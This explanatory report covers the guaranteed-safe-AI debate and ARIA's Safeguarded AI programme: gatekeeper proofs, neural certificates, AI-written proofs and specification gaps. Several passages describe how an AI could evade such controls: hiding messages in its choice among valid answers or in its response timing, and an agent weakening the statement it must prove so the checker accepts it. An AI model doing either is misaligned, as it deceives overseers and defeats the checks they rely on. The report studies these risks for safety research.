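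In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged that different people often make the two arguments. The complaint is justified where advocates present the framework as the answer to powerful general-purpose AI, but it applies much less to a proposal to protect a power grid.

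Ammann thinks many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of cases, and that securing critical infrastructure would make both hostile people and rogue AI less dangerous. Dickson also expects verified code to be worthwhile for power plants and water treatment, so the two sides nearly agree on software. Hatfield-Dodds also supports developing verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

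Even a technical output could carry a hidden message to the people who read it. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical problems have a single solution, so Ammann also suggests limiting how much choice the AI has. If 1,024 pumping schedules are acceptable, choosing one conveys 10 bits, and a thousand such choices could encode a text of about 1,250 characters. A reader of the reply pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information. The defence is sound in principle but weakens as the system does more useful work.

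### Cost, timing and tampering

Proofs about software have historically taken a huge amount of skilled labour. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the labour per system to fall, because developers can reuse a specification and a world model for later AI systems. That is plausible for a gate that stays in one place, such as the one at the reservoir, where a new AI requires no new proof. But each new domain needs its own world model, which people have to keep up to date.

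Both sides expected AI to help with proofs. Ammann reported that the success rate of AI provers on one set of mathematical problems had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. Dickson's fourth objection is about the other half of the work, which is describing the world and defining harm. Experts have spent millions of hours on such problems, and Dickson thinks AI won't transform this work until it is superhuman, which would be too late. Ammann expects narrow AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in them, while people audit the results. Progress in theorem proving doesn't settle this disagreement, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that a model describes the world correctly. If people have to audit every model, their time may become the main constraint.

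Dickson's last objection is that a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser doesn't show that the physical machine matches the proof's description, since the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device. A cryptographic signature can show that a device holds a certain key and that nobody has altered the proof, but not that the factory wired the device correctly, so people would still need to inspect the hardware or trust its maker. Dickson is right that such proofs would be harder to verify than ordinary mathematical ones.

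Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that people would use only restricted systems. Anyone could ask a tool which action to take next, pass the answer to a robot and repeat, turning the tool into an agent. Omohundro proposes infrastructure that blocks any action that lacks a proof, regardless of who requests it. This protects only machines with such checks, and Omohundro acknowledges that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm.

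One project Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed would test the physical side of the programme on a small scale by producing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the comments on their post, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would attempt this or that the attempt would fail. Under the terms negotiated with a supporter of the framework, Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has both verified such a design and made at least three working copies. The supporter wins if experts have seriously tried to pick the lock by the end of 2027 and failed.

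## 2024 to 2026: the Safeguarded AI programme and the falling cost of proof

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has probably been the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author on the guaranteed safe AI framework. In 2024 he hoped to show that AI could run something like an electricity grid under a proven limit on the risk of harm. By 2026 the programme was focusing first on cybersecurity, where AI agents would help prove that important software is secure.

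### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, starts from the limits of testing, which can't cover the prompts nobody tried or the many ways users can build a model into other software. He wanted a guarantee of the form

for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p.

Here I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. For an electricity grid, one condition C might specify the weather, the demand and the state of every power line on a particular morning. The guarantee is worst-case in that it must hold for every starting condition in I, but it allows for chance after that. In one of Dalrymple's examples, an AI controller may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

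To produce such guarantees, Dalrymple proposed a *gatekeeper*, a process that lets an AI system act only after a proof of its safety has passed a check. The process would use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in three roles. Some would help experts write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a safety specification, and people would review every change. Others would search for proofs. Another would be trained further into an autonomous system that is easy to verify. Operators could deploy this system if a formally verified checker accepted the proof of its safety.

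The plan resembled Christiano's more than most proposals for provably safe AI did, because the proof could be about the trained network itself. Dalrymple also allowed for checking each action while the system runs, as in the reservoir example.

ARIA divided the work into three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, a single non-profit was to receive £18 million for the machine-learning strand. For the applications, Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand in principle and that are hard mainly because they have so many parts. Those criteria suit power grids and supply chains but exclude most of the biological and social dangers that critics of guaranteed safe AI had called impossible to model.

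Dalrymple's larger, political hope was that leading AI developers would agree to use superhuman AI only under quantitative guarantees. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that they could rationally do so if the restrictions lasted less than about 15 years and the restricted systems earned more than about 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI could. A successful demonstration was meant to persuade people that both conditions were realistic.

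### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, matched his impression. He now expected AI to gain many of the abilities the funded team was meant to develop soon, even without the team's work. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

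The £18 million went to the tools. This was more than the earlier call for the software platform and its user interfaces, which Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice had put at £14.2 million in total.

These reasons for spending money differently don't bear on whether the plan would have worked. Up to five teams had spent three and a half months writing proposals, but nobody had started the main research. So the programme has produced no evidence about whether a powerful network can be trained to be provably safe, the part of the plan closest to Christiano's hope. General progress in AI also helps the gatekeeper's three roles unequally. Better models are better at drafting mathematical descriptions and finding proofs, but greater capability doesn't in itself make a network easier to verify.

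ARIA next changed the applications strand, which had begun with nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let their projects finish but dropped the planned second round for physical systems such as grids. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the demonstrations were meant to show companies a much less risky way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. This original strategy made sense only if dangerous dual-use AI might otherwise stay out of public reach, and ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar objection to guaranteed safe AI when he doubted that people would use only restricted systems.

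Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had answered the framework's critics, took over as director. Her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), drops the plan to win early international agreement on gatekeepers, which she now considers less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Controllers for energy, transport and medical devices are still planned for later, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

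Software is easier to verify than a power grid because a program already has a precise meaning, so the verifier needs much less of a world model. Verifying software is also urgent because attackers can use AI models to find flaws. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), mentions that one Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and that another found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, which patching removes only one at a time.

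ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call's terms, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for one week, and the final week is for reviewing the result and picking a harder target. The first cycle was due to begin in September 2026, and ARIA has so far described the projects' aims but not their results.

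One of the earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled its processes mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. This is useful groundwork, but it isn't a system running under a guarantee. The most concrete published results come from research on certificates, which the programme partly funds.

### A certificate for a random walk

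A *neural certificate* is a small network that serves as evidence for a claim about another system. A simple game of chance can illustrate the idea without a network.

A game starts with a counter at 2. At each step the counter goes up by 1 with probability 0.4 and down by 1 with probability 0.6. The game stops when the counter reaches 0, and reaching 10 counts as a disaster. The game has no fixed length, so simulations can only estimate how likely the disaster is.

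To prove a limit, give each position x the value

V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10).

A step up multiplies this value by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5. On average, the value after one step is therefore

(0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5) × V(x) = (0.6 + 0.4) × V(x) = V(x).

No step changes the expected value of V, so it stays at V(2), or about 0.039, however long the game lasts. V is never negative and equals 1 at position 10, so if the counter reaches 10 with probability p, the expected value is at least p. Therefore p is at most about 0.039.

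The exact probability is about 0.022. The bound is higher because it doesn't account for the remaining value of V, about 0.017, when the counter reaches 0.

A function whose expected value never rises is called a *supermartingale*. To check one, a verifier only has to look one step ahead from each position, and the result holds for games of every length. Finding a good V may take ingenuity, but the verifier doesn't need to know how it was found.

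The proof assumes that the probability is 0.4. If the true figure is 0.45, the chance of disaster is about 7.7 per cent, nearly twice the proved limit of 3.9 per cent. The arithmetic is still correct, but it applies to a game with different odds. Someone who knows only that the probability is at most 0.45 can replace 1.5 with 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. The expected value then never rises for any probability up to 0.45, but the limit increases to about 20 per cent.

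### Certificates that a network learns

A short calculation gives V for the counter, but nobody knows a formula for a drone in gusty wind, so researchers train a network to act as V. A learner adjusts the network until it meets the certificate's conditions on a sample of states. A verifier then searches the whole set of states for one where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the sample and retrains the network. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate, however unreliable the training was.

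A trained network only approximates the function it is supposed to learn, so that function must satisfy the conditions with some margin. In the counter game, V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10) has no margin because its expected value stays exactly level. Replacing 1.5 with 1.3 makes the expected value fall by about 1.8 per cent at each step, so a network within 0.9 per cent of the new function at every position would still pass the check. However, the resulting limit is weaker, at about 12 per cent instead of 3.9 per cent.

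Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, used this loop to prove stability in systems without randomness. Their certificates are *Lyapunov functions*, which behave like energy: the value is positive everywhere except at the resting point and falls along every path. One of their examples has two variables that change at the rates

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

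A network with two hidden units was enough to prove the system stable within a circle of radius 100. The verifier found one counterexample to each of the first two versions and none to the third, which completed the proof.

The running time depended heavily on the size of the region, as it had in the first verifiers for classifiers. For a network with five hidden units, the loop took 0.14 seconds at a radius of 10 and 71 seconds at a radius of 500. For networks with two hidden layers, it always timed out at a radius of 200 or more. Abate and colleagues also can't guarantee that the loop ever ends.

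In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced a certificate for systems with randomness, much like the one for the counter. Its value is at most 1 wherever the system may start and at least some number λ wherever it is unsafe, so the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most 1/λ. Dividing the counter's V by its starting value puts it in this form. The value is then 1 at the start and about 25.6 at position 10, which again gives a bound of 1/25.6, or about 0.039. The certificate's value must also fall by at least a fixed amount at each step, on average, until the system reaches its target. This rules out a system that stays safe but never gets there. The method can train a controller together with its certificate or check an existing controller, and Žikelić and colleagues tried it on three control tasks.

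Long tasks need tighter limits on the risk at each stage. If a robot has to pass through five rooms, each with a proved success rate of 95 per cent, the guarantee for the whole journey is only 77 per cent. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, split tasks into stages in this way, with a separate controller and certificate for each. They also proved that the same kind of certificate implies a stricter limit on the risk than they had first shown, so combining stages weakens the guarantee less.

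When the controller is itself a network, this becomes full network verification, because the verifier has to follow a whole region of states through the controller, the equations of motion and then the certificate. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) does this with interval bound propagation, which needs the least computation of the early verifiers' methods. In one example, a network balances a pendulum upright despite random disturbances. The result is a guarantee about the controller's effects over time, which robustness proofs do not provide.

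### Certificates for computer chips

The clearest published result from ARIA's funding uses a neural network as the certificate for a system that contains no network. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) proves properties of digital circuits. One example is a controller that should keep filling and emptying a data buffer forever, so the claim to prove is that the buffer will always be full again at some later time.

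Their certificate is a *ranking function*, a countdown that starts at 8 when the buffer is empty, drops by one at each step, and reaches 1 when the buffer is full. The value has a lower limit, so it cannot keep falling for ever, and the buffer must eventually fill again. The learner trains this function, a neural network, on random runs of the circuit, then rounds its weights so that all the arithmetic uses whole numbers. A solver checks the rounded network on every possible single step, so the certificate avoids the rounding errors that affect other verifiers.

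Giacobbe and colleagues compared this method with existing tools on 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task.

| Tool | Tasks settled |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv (academic) | 117 |
| ABC (academic) | 57 |

The networks had two hidden layers, of eight and five units. Training usually took less than five minutes, and on 97 per cent of the tasks the solver's check took longer than the training. The method failed on all ten versions of a display controller, though the commercial tool settled all ten. It failed because training got stuck before the network met the conditions even on the sample. The benchmark consists of common design patterns, so the ranking might change on other circuits.

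The result is impressive for such small networks, and it shows why certificates appeal to people who want to use AI they don't trust. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the general method as training on samples from a model of the system, then checking with full knowledge of that model. A circuit design provides such a model exactly, and the laws of motion provide one for a pendulum. No such model exists for an assistant that talks to people, so a verifier would have nothing to check a certificate against.

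### Proofs written by AI agents

Until recently, finding proofs took enough work to justify setting formal methods aside. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has about 9,300 lines of code, and its proof took about 27 person-years. At that rate, roughly 340 lines per person-year, proving a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years.

AI has quickly reduced the work needed to produce proofs. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark that asked ordinary language models to write programs for 12,504 formal specifications and prove that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in a verification language for Rust programs and 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use.

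Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) gives two further signs of progress. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. Its team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

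These successes don't show that AI can verify a whole operating system, because, as ARIA acknowledges in its call, proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. But faster proofs would still help with smaller components. Software changes often, and a team that could finish a proof in days rather than years might be able to repeat it for every new version. It is therefore reasonable to expect verified software to become much more common.

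The benefit for neural networks is less certain. People had to write compact proofs about small transformers by hand, and AI agents could plausibly take over that work. But an agent can only find a short proof if one exists. If the only known argument splits a network into an enormous number of cases, writing each case faster doesn't help much. Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding agent, had trouble with mostly the same networks as the winner of the 2026 competition. For frontier language models, researchers still lack a statement worth proving.

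### Deciding what to prove

Some theorems are easy to state. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Given a formal proof, anyone who trusts the proof checker would need to read only that statement, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. The classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, is harder to check. It lists 18 infinite families and 26 individual groups, and somebody has to confirm that the formal definition of each is the intended one. If a definition were wrong, the checker would still accept a valid proof, but the proof would establish a different theorem from the one intended.

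Requirements for software have no such history of agreement. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Suppose the specification requires that the firewall never pass on a message from an unlisted machine. A firewall that blocks everything meets this requirement. Also requiring it to pass on every message from listed machines fixes that problem, but an attacker who takes over a listed machine can then send anything. A proof that the firewall meets its specification won't reveal this flaw, because the specification permits it.

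The theorem about zlib has a similar gap. It guarantees what users most need, that they get their data back, but it doesn't establish that the files get any smaller, since a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. People are unlikely to miss this omission because they can check file sizes. In a large system with thousands of such theorems, a harmful omission could be much harder to notice.

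AI can help people write specifications, but a proof checker offers no protection against a bad specification. Dalrymple pointed out that proof checkers are good for training AI models, because a program has to be correct in every case, not just pass a set of tests. This is true only if people fix the statement to be proved in advance. An agent that can edit the statement can weaken it to make the proof easier, and the checker will accept the result. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit from AI still depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the models are. She expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and part of the programme is developing tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions to review. In their dispute over guaranteed safe AI, Dickson had told her that describing the world would be harder to automate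 than proof, and much of this is conceded in the new thesis.

ARIA also funds attacks on software that already has a proof. When an attack on a verified component succeeds, the fault must lie in the specification, in the assumptions about what attackers can do, or in something the proof took for granted, such as the compiler or the chip. The attacks test for these faults, which the proof checker can't detect. An earlier US military research programme gives good reason to expect few attacks to succeed. Between 2012 and 2017, it built verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers failed to break.

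Many attackers don't need a software flaw. ARIA excludes deceptive emails, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware from the scope of its proofs, and estimates that the remaining attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The projects on containing AI agents will have the same limit. A proof could show that an agent never leaves the environment its operators put it in, but the agent could still do harm with the access they gave it.
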